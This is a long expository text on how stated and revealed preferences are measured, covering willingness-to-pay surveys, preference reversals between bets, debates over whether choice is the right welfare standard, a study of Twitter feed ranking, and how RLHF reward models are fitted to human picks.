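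The best-known failure of stated willingness to pay comes from a study that William Desvousges and colleagues carried out for Exxon. They asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

Defenders of contingent valuation replied that the survey had also described these numbers as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the bird population. Someone who cares whether the species survives could reasonably see little difference between them. Carson also pointed out that most surveys that test for scope find higher values for larger amounts. The NOAA panel had required an adequate response to scope, but it is hard to say how large a response is adequate. People usually value a second lake less than the first, so even sensible answers would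 not double when the number of lakes doubles.

Diamond and Hausman proposed a stricter test that allows for this. Suppose one group would pay $30 to protect lake A. A second group learns that lake A is already safe, at a cost to them of $30, and would pay $20 more to protect lake B. A third group should then be willing to pay $50 to protect both. If it would pay only $32, the survey passes the ordinary scope test, because $32 is more than $30, but the answers do not add up. Diminishing interest in lakes cannot explain the missing $18, since the second group's answer already reflects it. A survey that failed this test would give a different total depending on whether an agency asked about the lakes together or one at a time.

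### Survey values and market-based estimates

For places that people use, researchers can compare survey answers with values inferred from behaviour. The travel cost method estimates a lake's value from how far people drive to visit it. If visitors spend $40 worth of fuel and time to get there, the visit must be worth at least $40 to them. Hedonic pricing compares the prices of similar houses in areas with cleaner and dirtier air.

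In 1996 Carson and three other economists combined 616 such comparisons from 83 studies. On average, the survey values were 11 percent lower than the market-based ones, as Schmidt and Bijmolt also report. This is surprising because people overstated what they would pay in so many experiments.

The two results are compatible because the market-based values are also estimates that rest on assumptions, and nobody has actually paid those amounts. Suppose a family drives four hours in total and spends $20 on fuel. The trip cost $40 if the researcher values their time at $5 an hour, and $100 at $20 an hour. A survey value of $80 would be twice the first estimate but 20 percent below the second. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with real payments, although two unrelated methods would be unlikely to go wrong by similar amounts in hundreds of comparisons.

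The agreement suggests that people can give sensible answers about lakes they visit and air they breathe. It is weaker evidence about the Alaskan survey. Most households that said they would pay to protect that coast had never travelled there and did not own a house nearby, so there was no behaviour to compare with their answers.

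## Why different questions draw out different preferences

A person who exaggerates what she would pay may still rank the options correctly. But a person's ranking can change with the question, even when she answers sincerely. Psychologists first showed this with bets, which suit such experiments because their average value is easy to calculate and experimenters can play them for real money.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

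Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky bet | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

A bet's expected value is the average result of playing it many times. For the risky bet, it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2, or $3.94.

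In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet they would rather play in each of six pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safe bet about half of the time but put the higher price on the risky bet 88 percent of the time. Of the students, 127 (73 percent) put the higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Choosing the risky bet but putting the higher price on the safe one was rare, and 83 percent of the students never did it.

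Careless answers cannot explain this pattern. Suppose each student truly preferred one bet in each pair and sometimes reported the other by mistake. If these true preferences were evenly divided, students would have priced each kind of bet higher equally often, however many mistakes they made. If most students truly preferred the same kind of bet, their choices could have split evenly only if they chose almost at random. But 65 percent of them never described a preference as "slight", and they felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others.

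Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from its prize and adjusting downwards. The safe bet's $4 prize needs almost no adjustment because that bet nearly always wins, but the risky bet's $16 prize needs a large one, and people stop too soon. On average, the students priced the safe bets 7 cents below their expected value and the risky bets $3.56 above theirs. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they compare the bets in other ways.

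A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The larger the risky bet's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the risky bet higher, but the size of the prizes did not affect which bet they chose. Possible losses affected which bet people chose but not which they priced higher. People chose the safe bet 73 percent of the time when the risky bet had the larger possible loss and 34 percent when it had the smaller one.

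In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for money, and 11 of them reversed at least once. In an interview published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen a safe bet over a risky one three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet, the most it could pay, and 550 for the risky one. He said he was satisfied with his answers, although someone could exploit them by selling him the risky bet for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet, and buying that back for 400. He would then own neither bet and have lost 150 points.

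The experimenters tried to talk the 11 students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how someone could take their points, and two refused to change.

### Attempts to remove the effect

Economists had good reason to doubt these results, because most of the students had only imagined the bets. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino. According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), for one pair of bets, 87 percent of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the risky one.

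In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a study to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", as Slovic recounts. They listed thirteen possible explanations that would make the effect irrelevant to economics. One was that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, so economists ran the new study. Grether and Plott also paid participants according to their decisions, let them say they liked two bets equally, and controlled for the order of the tasks. The reversals persisted and even seemed more common with real money at stake, although economists dispute the measure behind that comparison.

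Incentive alignment therefore does not guarantee that two procedures will agree. Even a careful person who starts from the prize can adjust too little.

In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out which answers caused the reversals. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet, then prices it at $3.50 and the risky bet at $6. The researchers would offer her a choice between the risky bet and, say, $5 in cash. If she takes the $5, she has overpriced the bet, because she said she would not sell it for less than $6. Overpricing the risky bet accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals. Only 10 percent came from circular choices, such as safe bet over risky bet, risky bet over $5, and $5 over safe bet. The results show that people's prices poorly predicted their own choices between a bet and cash, though they do not prove that choices reveal what people really want.

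People may give prizes too much weight when they set prices because both are amounts of money. Psychologists use the term scale compatibility for this tendency to give a feature more weight when the answer is in the same units. In another study from 1990, replacing cash prizes with things like a week of free films reduced the rate of reversals from 41 to 24 percent. The effect also occurs without gambling. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74 percent took the earlier payment. But when they named the immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, 75 percent asked for more for the later one.

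### The most important attribute

Prices and choices can also disagree because people rely more on the most important attribute when choosing. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic demonstrated this prominence effect in 1988 with two road safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year:

| | Deaths per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

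When people chose between the programmes, 67 percent picked X, which saves more lives. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive, a task called matching. Someone who wrote that X would be as good as Y at a cost of $40 million should prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4 percent of the matching answers favoured X.

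People can easily justify choosing X, to themselves and others, by saying that it saves more lives, and they can do so without deciding how much money a life is worth. Matching requires them to decide. Someone who fills in $40 million as the cost of X is willing to pay up to $28 million more to save another 70 people, or $400,000 each.

The same disagreement affects the environmental surveys that governments use. In a 1993 experiment, Julie Irwin and colleagues asked people about an improvement in air quality and a better computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41 percent reversed their preference in this way. An agency could therefore conclude that the public cares more or less about air quality depending on whether it asked people to choose or to name a price.

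Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing than when rating, and least often when matching or pricing. When people said how strongly they preferred one option to the other, as they do in Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), their answers resembled choices.

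This research usually treats the difference between tasks as a change in the weights people give to each attribute. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that this account did not fit their data on bets, and proposed that the question changes how people combine the information. For example, people might add the appeal of the prize to the appeal of the odds when rating a bet, but multiply the prize by the odds when pricing it. If only the weights differ, a forecaster can correct the ratings by increasing the weight on the most important attribute, but if the rule for combining attributes differs, no set of weights will turn one kind of answer into the other.

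### Huber's advice to match the task to the decision

Joel Huber, who worked on the refrigerator study, applied this research to conjoint analysis in 1997. He argued that each task directs people's attention and changes both their expectations and the weight they give each attribute. A shopper who rates attributes one at a time has to think about noise even if she would never have noticed it in a store. If every refrigerator in the survey costs between $700 and $1,100, she may come to see $700 as cheap.

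Huber estimated that people give the most important attribute 20 to 30 percent more weight when choosing than when rating, which can be enough to reverse a forecast. Suppose price is the most important attribute to a shopper, and her ratings imply that paying $700 instead of $900 is worth 2 points to her and low electricity use is worth 2.3. The ratings predict that she will choose an efficient $900 model over a wasteful $700 one. If price counts for 25 percent more when she chooses, the $200 saving is worth 2.5 points and she will take the cheaper model. Participants in the refrigerator study also gave more weight to energy cost when rating and to price when choosing.

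He also estimated that people put 30 to 40 percent more weight on the worst levels of attributes when choosing products than when rating them, as one would expect if they choose partly by ruling products out. Suppose the best level of each attribute is worth 1 point, the middle level 0 and the worst −1. In the ratings, a very quiet refrigerator from a disliked brand then has the same total as one that is average in both respects. If the worst levels count for 35 percent more in choices, the quiet model's total is 0.35 points lower than the average model's. With a scale of 1, the logit rule predicts that people would choose the quiet model 41 percent of the time instead of half. A manufacturer who relied on ratings would therefore overestimate demand for products with one excellent feature and one terrible one.

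Huber advised matching the task to the decision being forecast. To predict which crisps people will take from a crowded shelf, a researcher might show them a crowded shelf and ask them to pick. A family that spends weeks comparing houses may go through the attributes one by one, so a task that makes people do the same could predict the family's decision better than a quick choice would.

Following this advice requires knowing how people will make the decision, and companies often don't. A task that resembles the decision can also predict worse than one that doesn't, if it provides too little information. In Netzer and Srinivasan's experiments, comparing attributes two at a time was better than ACA's product comparisons at predicting how people ranked complete cameras.

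### Constructed preferences

When two sincere answers conflict, Slovic thinks that often neither is the person's real preference. He argues that when a decision is important, complex or unfamiliar, people have no stored list of preferences to consult. They construct a preference while answering, using methods the question brings to mind, such as starting from a number and adjusting it, or looking for a good reason to pick one option. Different questions bring different methods to mind and so produce different preferences.

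In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people have ready-made values even for ordinary products. They showed 55 business students six items, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each item, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could determine whether they actually bought something.

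The digits have nothing to do with what a keyboard is worth, but students with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 for it on average, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Each fifth had only about 11 students, so these averages are uncertain. Across the six products, students with numbers above the median stated values 57 to 107 percent higher than the rest.

The students' rankings were much more stable than their prices. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard more than the trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, and that an arbitrary influence can determine which price in that range she gives. Suppose she would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and agrees to pay $25. If she is then asked about a rare wine, she will name more than $25, because it would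 make no sense to value the better wine less. Her answers are consistent with each other, but they all depend on the first.

A researcher who sees only the consistent answers could easily mistake them for evidence of a stable preference. Market data have the same problem. If shoppers remember what they paid before and try to be consistent, their purchases can pass the tests of revealed preference theory even though the price they started from was arbitrary.

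### Discovered preferences

Plott, whose attempt to remove preference reversals had failed, later defended stable preferences in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises this discovered preference hypothesis as the claim that people have coherent preferences but do not always act on them. On this account, people are open to all kinds of bias in an unfamiliar task, but with enough practice and a strong enough incentive they make choices that reflect what they wanted all along.

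On this view, people in the early experiments on bets had not yet learned the task. Experiments that gave people more practice offer some support. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu in 1990, and James Cox and Grether a few years later, ran markets in which people repeated the task, saw the results and lost money if they were inconsistent. Slovic writes that these experiments eradicated the reversals, but Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether reduced them.

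But consistency alone does not show that people discovered an existing preference. A person who keeps losing money because she prices the risky bet higher but chooses the safer one could stop the losses either by lowering her price or by choosing the risky bet. To show that people had discovered a preference, a study would need to find that those who start with different answers end up with the same ones.

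An experiment by Ariely and colleagues comes close to this test. First, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Then, in each of nine rounds, everyone stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The computer drew a random price each round, and anyone who had asked for less heard the sound and was paid that price.

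People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. Ariely and colleagues found that the effect did not fade with experience. This is a serious problem for Plott's hypothesis, because the participants knew exactly what they were pricing, practised repeatedly and had money at stake. The size of the effect is less certain, because Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a smaller one when they repeated the experiment in 2014.

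Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, reached the opposite conclusion about practice. They studied surveys that ask whether a person would pay one amount, then ask about a different amount. If she accepts $20, for example, the interviewer might ask about $40, and if she refuses, about $10. The first amount usually influences the second answer, much as the social security numbers influenced the students' prices. But when people valued things repeatedly, their answers converged towards what standard economic theory predicts. Bateman and colleagues reject the idea that people have a preference ready for the first question, and also the idea that an arbitrary starting point has a lasting influence.

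The two studies may have tested different kinds of learning. Someone who answers several pairs of yes-or-no questions learns how the questions work, including that the interviewer will ask about a second cost, and may then stop treating the first cost as a hint about the right answer. The people who listened to the sound had a simpler task but no way to find out what a fair payment would be, so repeating the task gave them little reason to revise their first answer.

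Other experiments on practice have produced mixed results. Sugden and three colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis in the late 1990s and early 2000s with choices that contradicted the standard theory of decisions under risk. The contradictions often persisted after people repeated the tasks for money, sometimes in a market.

Kahneman also objected to the hypothesis because Plott used psychology only to explain errors, as though accurate choices needed no explanation. He compared this with studying eyesight. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Similarly, the habit of starting from a bet's prize and adjusting it slightly gives a good price for the safe bet and a bad one for the risky bet.

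Kahneman thought that people can sometimes tell which of two conflicting answers they stand by. In one example, people imagine losing either a theatre ticket or the same amount of cash. Some would buy a ticket after losing the cash but would not replace a lost ticket. Kahneman observed informally that people who considered the lost ticket first often changed their answer to "buy" after considering the lost cash, while those who considered the cash first stayed with "buy". In other cases, such as a choice between medical programmes described by lives saved or lives lost, people saw the conflict but could not resolve it. Practice might reveal a settled preference in cases like the lost ticket, but there may be none to find in cases like the medical programmes.

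### What each position implies for a forecast

If Slovic is right, a researcher should reproduce the circumstances in which people will decide, such as the prices on display, the order of the options and the time available, because those circumstances help to determine the preference. A survey that predicts purchases well in a store may fail online, even if the shoppers and refrigerators are the same. Asking the question in several ways would also help. If people's choices, their ratings and the prices they say they would pay all favour the efficient refrigerator, the prediction is safer than if only one of them does.

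If Plott is right, researchers should give people practice and feedback and give more weight to their later answers. The warm-up effect in the refrigerator study fits his view, although the exercise could instead have helped people construct a preference.

Even on Plott's view, giving respondents practice will not improve every forecast. People might like a new coffee's sweetness at first but dislike it after ten cups. A survey of people who have drunk ten cups would then predict repeat sales well but first purchases badly. People buy a refrigerator perhaps once in twelve years, so most buyers will be inexperienced when they choose. Respondents' answers before practice, including their biases, may predict those purchases better than the more considered answers they would give after practice.

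Plott's hypothesis implies that when people buy something often, an arbitrary influence on their first purchase should fade, so one survey of experienced buyers could forecast their choices in many settings. If preferences are instead constructed, experienced buyers could still be influenced by how a store presents the products, and a forecast made for one store would need to be checked in another.

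The keyboard experiment suggests that companies launching a new product should trust predicted rankings more than predicted amounts. Anyone could have predicted that nearly all the students would value the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security numbers. But to predict how many of them would pay $40 for it, a forecaster would have had to know which number each student had just considered. In a store, that number might be a recommended price on the label or the price of the model on the next shelf. Sales forecasts based on a survey that leaves it out could be wrong even if every respondent answers carefully.

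## Whether actual choice is the right standard

A test of predictive validity treats every mismatch between an answer and a choice as a fault in the answer. That suits a manufacturer deciding how many refrigerators to build, because it needs to know what people will buy, whether or not they choose wisely. But others ask about preferences to help the people who answer. A doctor may ask a patient how she feels about side effects before recommending a treatment, and an employer may ask its workers how much they want to save before designing a pension plan. If the workers say they want to save a tenth of their pay and then save nothing, the employer has to consider whether their answers were wrong or they are failing to do what they want.

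### Why economists trust choices

A shopper who tells an interviewer that she would pay $200 more for an efficient refrigerator loses nothing if this is untrue. She may even enjoy saying it, because it lets her think of herself as someone who cares about the environment. But she has to spend the extra $200 if she buys the refrigerator. Anyone with the sales records can also check whether she bought it, while how much she cares can't be observed. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) recounts that economists have historically dismissed what people say about their own preferences because behaviour has real consequences and talk usually doesn't.

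These advantages have limits. Beshears and colleagues point out that people also act to make an impression, for example by buying an electric car partly so the neighbours will see it. And a cost makes people choose carefully only if they notice it. Someone who has forgotten a $10 monthly subscription keeps paying for it, but that doesn't mean she prefers it to the $10.

Another reason to rely on choices is political, since somebody else might otherwise decide what is good for people. Beshears and colleagues think choices are often mistaken, but they would still prefer consumer autonomy to government paternalism if they had to pick one.

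In 1973 the economist Amartya Sen objected to Samuelson's proposal to infer preferences from choice alone. He argued that choices also reflect things like duty, habit and limited options. A man who visits his aunt every Sunday, for example, may enjoy her company, feel obliged to go, or go out of habit. As long as nothing changes, an observer who knows only about his past visits will correctly predict the next one, whatever his reason. But the reason matters for judging whether the visits are good for him, and for predicting what he will do once conditions change. If a cousin moves in with the aunt, a man who went out of duty may stop going, while one who enjoys her company probably won't.

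### Conditions under which choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that a choice may not reflect a person's true interests: she accepted a default, the decision was complicated, she had little experience with it, a seller's marketing influenced her, or the costs and benefits came at different times.

Their evidence on defaults comes from four American companies that changed how employees joined their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 percent belonged to their company's plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86 and 96 percent did.

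This is a serious problem for anyone who uses choices to judge a survey. Suppose 70 percent of employees say they want to join a savings plan, but 35 percent join when they have to sign up and 90 percent when enrolment is automatic. The survey would overstate participation by 35 percentage points where employees have to sign up and understate it by 20 where enrolment is automatic. A researcher with data from only one company might conclude that people exaggerate how much they want to save, or that they understate it, depending on that company's enrolment rule.

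There is also evidence for the other warning signs. Every ten funds added to a retirement plan lower participation by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, although employees could ignore the extra funds. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time someone pays a fee, the chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third. It is hard to believe that the new customers wanted to pay a $30 late fee. As for marketing, some funds that track the same American share index charge about ten times as much as others, and differences in customer service don't explain the gap.

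When effort comes before its benefit, a person can have two conflicting preferences without misunderstanding anything. Suppose going to the gym takes someone 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit the next day, and she gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. On Monday, she compares an effort of 2 with a benefit of 3 and plans to go on Wednesday. On Wednesday, the effort counts in full, so she compares 4 with 3 and stays at home. If she told a researcher on Monday that she would go, she was wrong about what she would do but accurately reported what she preferred at the time.

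Beshears and colleagues describe a company where two thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of this group said they would raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. One could dismiss their answers as self-flattery, since it is easy to say one should save more.

A better test is to make it easier for people to do what they say they want. Two companies gave employees who weren't in the plan a simple way to join at a preset savings rate, while keeping all the existing options. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points. Another company required new employees to say yes or no to the plan. Enrolment was between the rates under voluntary sign-up and automatic enrolment, slightly closer to the automatic rate. Some of the people who hadn't joined evidently had no strong objection to saving, so failing to sign up was poor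 evidence that someone who said they wanted to save didn't mean it.

### Relying on choices that never reverse

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to keep choice as the standard even when people's choices conflict. It counts option A as better for a person than option B only if she never chooses B when both are available, regardless of the default, how the options are presented, or when she chooses.

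In the pension example, 35 percent of employees join when they have to sign up, and 90 percent stay in when enrolment is automatic. Assuming that everyone who would sign up would also stay in if enrolled automatically, 35 percent participate under both rules, 10 percent under neither, and 55 percent follow the default. By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, joining is better for the 35 percent and staying out is better for the 10 percent, but the standard doesn't determine which is better for the other 55 percent.

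It can also turn an unstable price into a range. Suppose a student would pay up to $56 for a keyboard after considering a high number and up to $16 after considering a low one, like the groups in the social security experiment. In either case she would buy it for $10 and refuse it for $70, so we can say that buying is better for her at $10 and refusing is better at $70. Between $16 and $56, she would buy it in one case and refuse it in the other, so we can't tell which is better for her.

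An attraction of the proposal is that it never ranks options in a circle, however inconsistent the person is. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. If someone offered her all three, she could not choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. She would have to choose nothing, which contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that people choose something from any set of options. ("Taking nothing" can itself be one of the options.)

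Such a cautious standard may leave a great deal undecided. Testing people under more conditions can only remove rankings, not add them. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. They accept that either strawberry jam or nothing could be best for her.

To get more definite answers, they suggest discarding choices that people make without understanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look for traffic only on the left, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit. Psychological evidence or tests of what people know could help identify less obvious mistakes. A shopper who never saw the energy label inside a refrigerator's door chose without knowing what the refrigerator costs to run, so there is a good case for discarding her choice.

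But this doesn't help with the woman who plans to go to the gym and then stays at home, because she understands her options both times. One could trust Monday's decision because she made it free from temptation, or Wednesday's because she didn't know how tired she would feel until then. Bernheim and Rangel explain why asking her which decision should count doesn't resolve this. If she answers in advance, she is making another advance decision, and we have no neutral reason to give it priority.

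Bernheim and Rangel use evidence other than choices only to decide which choices to discard. Beshears and colleagues would also give "some standing" to what people say about their own interests. The difference matters for the 55 percent of employees who follow the default. If most of them say they are saving too little, Beshears and colleagues would count that as a reason to enrol them automatically, as long as they can opt out. It seems reasonable to use their answers, since their choices provide no guidance.

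### Choosing something other than the happiest option

One could instead judge choices by whether they make people happy. Bernheim thinks attempts to define welfare as measurable well-being run into serious conceptual difficulties. There is also evidence that people don't choose only for happiness.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people, including patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell University students. One scenario described two jobs. The first paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only 6. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier, but some answered only one question.

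Across all 13 scenarios, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time. The other 17 percent were concentrated in decisions that matter more. When students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5 percent of their answers conflicted. When they chose between following their interests and pursuing a practical career, 38 percent did. (These figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.)

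In the career scenario, 62 percent of the students thought following their interests would make them happier, but only 30 percent said they would do it. Careless answers are unlikely to explain this, since random mistakes could move 62 percent towards 50 but not below it.

People gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their happiness in all seven scenarios that involved a trade-off with money. A researcher who asked only which job would make people happier would therefore underestimate how many would take the better-paid one. The forecast would be wrong, but people's answers about happiness and choice could both be true. Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped explain choices, even after accounting for the person's own happiness. A student who takes a dull job to support her parents may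 correctly predict that another job would make her happier.

Only 7 percent of the students said that any such conflicts in their answers were mistakes, though 23 percent thought they would regret them. Many respondents also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28 percent of cases it differed from the one they said they would choose. Some of these people may have expected to give in to temptation.

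All the choices were hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of stated preference. Asking the same people both questions may also have encouraged them to give different answers. The gap between the share who said they would choose an option and the share who thought it would make them happier averaged 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when different people answered each.

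### Huber's laptop question

In 1997 Joel Huber asked which preference procedure you would trust to pick a laptop for you. He favoured tasks that make people reflect on what they want, even though they may be worse at predicting what people buy in the short run.

Actual choice may be the wrong standard because a shopper might spend only half an hour in a store choosing a laptop she will use for years. She may be drawn to a bright screen and hardly notice the laptop's weight, since she lifts it only once. If she then has to carry it to work every day, she will wish she had paid more attention to its weight. A procedure that made her compare weight with screen quality could pick a better laptop for her than the one she would buy, but its pick would count as an error in a test of predictive validity.

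However, people might trust a long interview just because it seems thorough. Benjamin and colleagues describe the psychologist Christopher Hsee's theory that people choosing between products give too much weight to things they can measure and too little to how much they will enjoy the product. Reflection could make this worse. Someone who carefully compares gigabytes and processor speeds may choose a laptop whose keyboard she hates, and end up less happy than a shopper who picked one because she liked using it in the store.

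Researchers could test Huber's intuition by giving people laptops picked for them by either a reflective procedure or a quick choice task, assigned at random. Six months later, they could offer everyone a free swap for the laptop the other procedure would have picked. If 15 percent of the reflective group accepted, compared with 30 percent of the quick-choice group, that would favour reflection even if the quick task had been better at predicting purchases in a store. Some people will keep a laptop they dislike to avoid moving their files, but this should affect both groups about equally.

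This test still uses choice as the standard, but the choices come from people who have experience with the options. Beshears and colleagues similarly recommend giving more weight to what people do after they have had time to learn. If Huber is right, reflective answers might predict returns and repeat purchases better than they predict first purchases.

### A social media feed ranked by what users say they want

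Social media companies rank posts largely by predicting what each user will click on, share or reply to. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compares this use of revealed preferences with what users say they want to see.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed, which is what a chronological feed would show. Participants saw all the posts in random order and said what emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

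This table gives the average difference between the algorithm's posts and the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed in the post | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed in the post | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
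| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average post the algorithm picked would be angrier than 68 percent of the chronological posts. Participants had chosen to follow all the accounts that the chronological posts came from, so their taste in accounts cannot explain the difference.

Participants did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their feed. Choosing to reply to an infuriating post is different from choosing to see more like it, so these results don't establish that users secretly like angry politics and won't admit it. As with the old studies of attitudes, the measure doesn't match the behaviour that researchers want to know about. Users could switch to the chronological feed, but those who never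 did may have just accepted the default.

Engagement may also reflect real conflicts in what people value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the mismatch between X's feed and the stated values of 715 American users to tensions in what those users engage with.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the collected posts each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but it may also have reinforced people's existing views by favouring posts they agreed with. That could happen if people reject hostile posts from either side and polite posts from their opponents. Such a feed might be exactly what each user wants and still harm public debate, and neither clicks nor survey answers about one's own feed can measure that harm.

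Nobody used the third feed, so we cannot tell from the study whether people would be happier with it or would get bored and leave. To find out, a platform could have people use each feed for a month and then require them to pick one, with no default. If most of those who had asked for calmer posts went back to the angrier feed, we would have much better reason to doubt what they had said.

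## Human feedback for AI as a way of measuring preferences

The calmer Twitter feed came from asking people which posts they wanted to see. Companies that make AI chatbots ask a similar question, but they use the answers to change what the chatbot writes. A person reads a prompt, such as a request to explain how a heat pump works, and picks the better of two answers. The company collects thousands of these picks and uses them to fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer by how much people are likely to prefer it. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

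Engineers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to a chapter published by Manning, it emerged for tasks where a rule for success is hard to write down. For example, a program can check who won a chess game, but not whether an explanation of heat pumps is clear.

Asking raters to choose between two AI answers and fitting a reward model to their choices is an elicitation procedure much like a choice experiment with two options per menu. The choices are usually hypothetical, since a paid rater has no use for either answer. Visitors to LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots, ask their own questions before they vote, so they may have a use for the answers.

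### From picks to scores

Most reward models use a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give a version equivalent to this one:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers. The formula is the logit rule for two options, with the scale set to 1. That rule gives A a probability of exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)), and dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*_A) gives the formula above. If A scores 0.85 points more than B, then exp(−0.85) is about 0.43 and the formula gives 1/1.43, or about 0.70, so the reward model predicts that about 70 percent of people will choose A.

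Training finds the scores by maximum likelihood, as in a choice experiment. Each pick of A raises the gap between the two scores in proportion to the predicted probability of B, here 0.30, and each pick of B lowers it in proportion to the predicted probability of A, 0.70. If 70 of 100 raters pick A, the changes cancel (70 × 0.30 = 30 × 0.70) and the gap stays at 0.85. If 80 pick A, it grows. The reward model calculates scores from the text, so these adjustments also change the scores of similar answers that nobody has judged.

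Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a score as an absolute measure of quality. A rater who must pick one of two wrong explanations of heat pumps cannot reject both, just as a shopper cannot reject every product in a survey that has no option to buy nothing.

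### How often reward models predict the pick

A reward model's accuracy is its hit rate on comparisons that researchers did not use to build it, with the higher-scoring answer as the predicted choice. *DualEval* (2026) reports hit rates for two reward models on votes from a chatbot comparison site:

| Type of question | Votes | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 74% | 57% |
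| Mathematics | 120 | 88% | 71% |
| General | 376 | 74% | 60% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 72% | 66% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Both models did best on mathematics, perhaps because people largely agree that a correct answer is better than an incorrect one. The test excluded tie votes, which makes it easier.

Much higher figures often come from a different kind of test. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues examined scored 84 percent, even though it had to pick one answer out of four on most questions. But they labelled most answers as right or wrong by checking them, not by asking people which they preferred. Unlike the votes, their test therefore shows whether a reward model can recognise a good answer rather than whether it can predict a choice.

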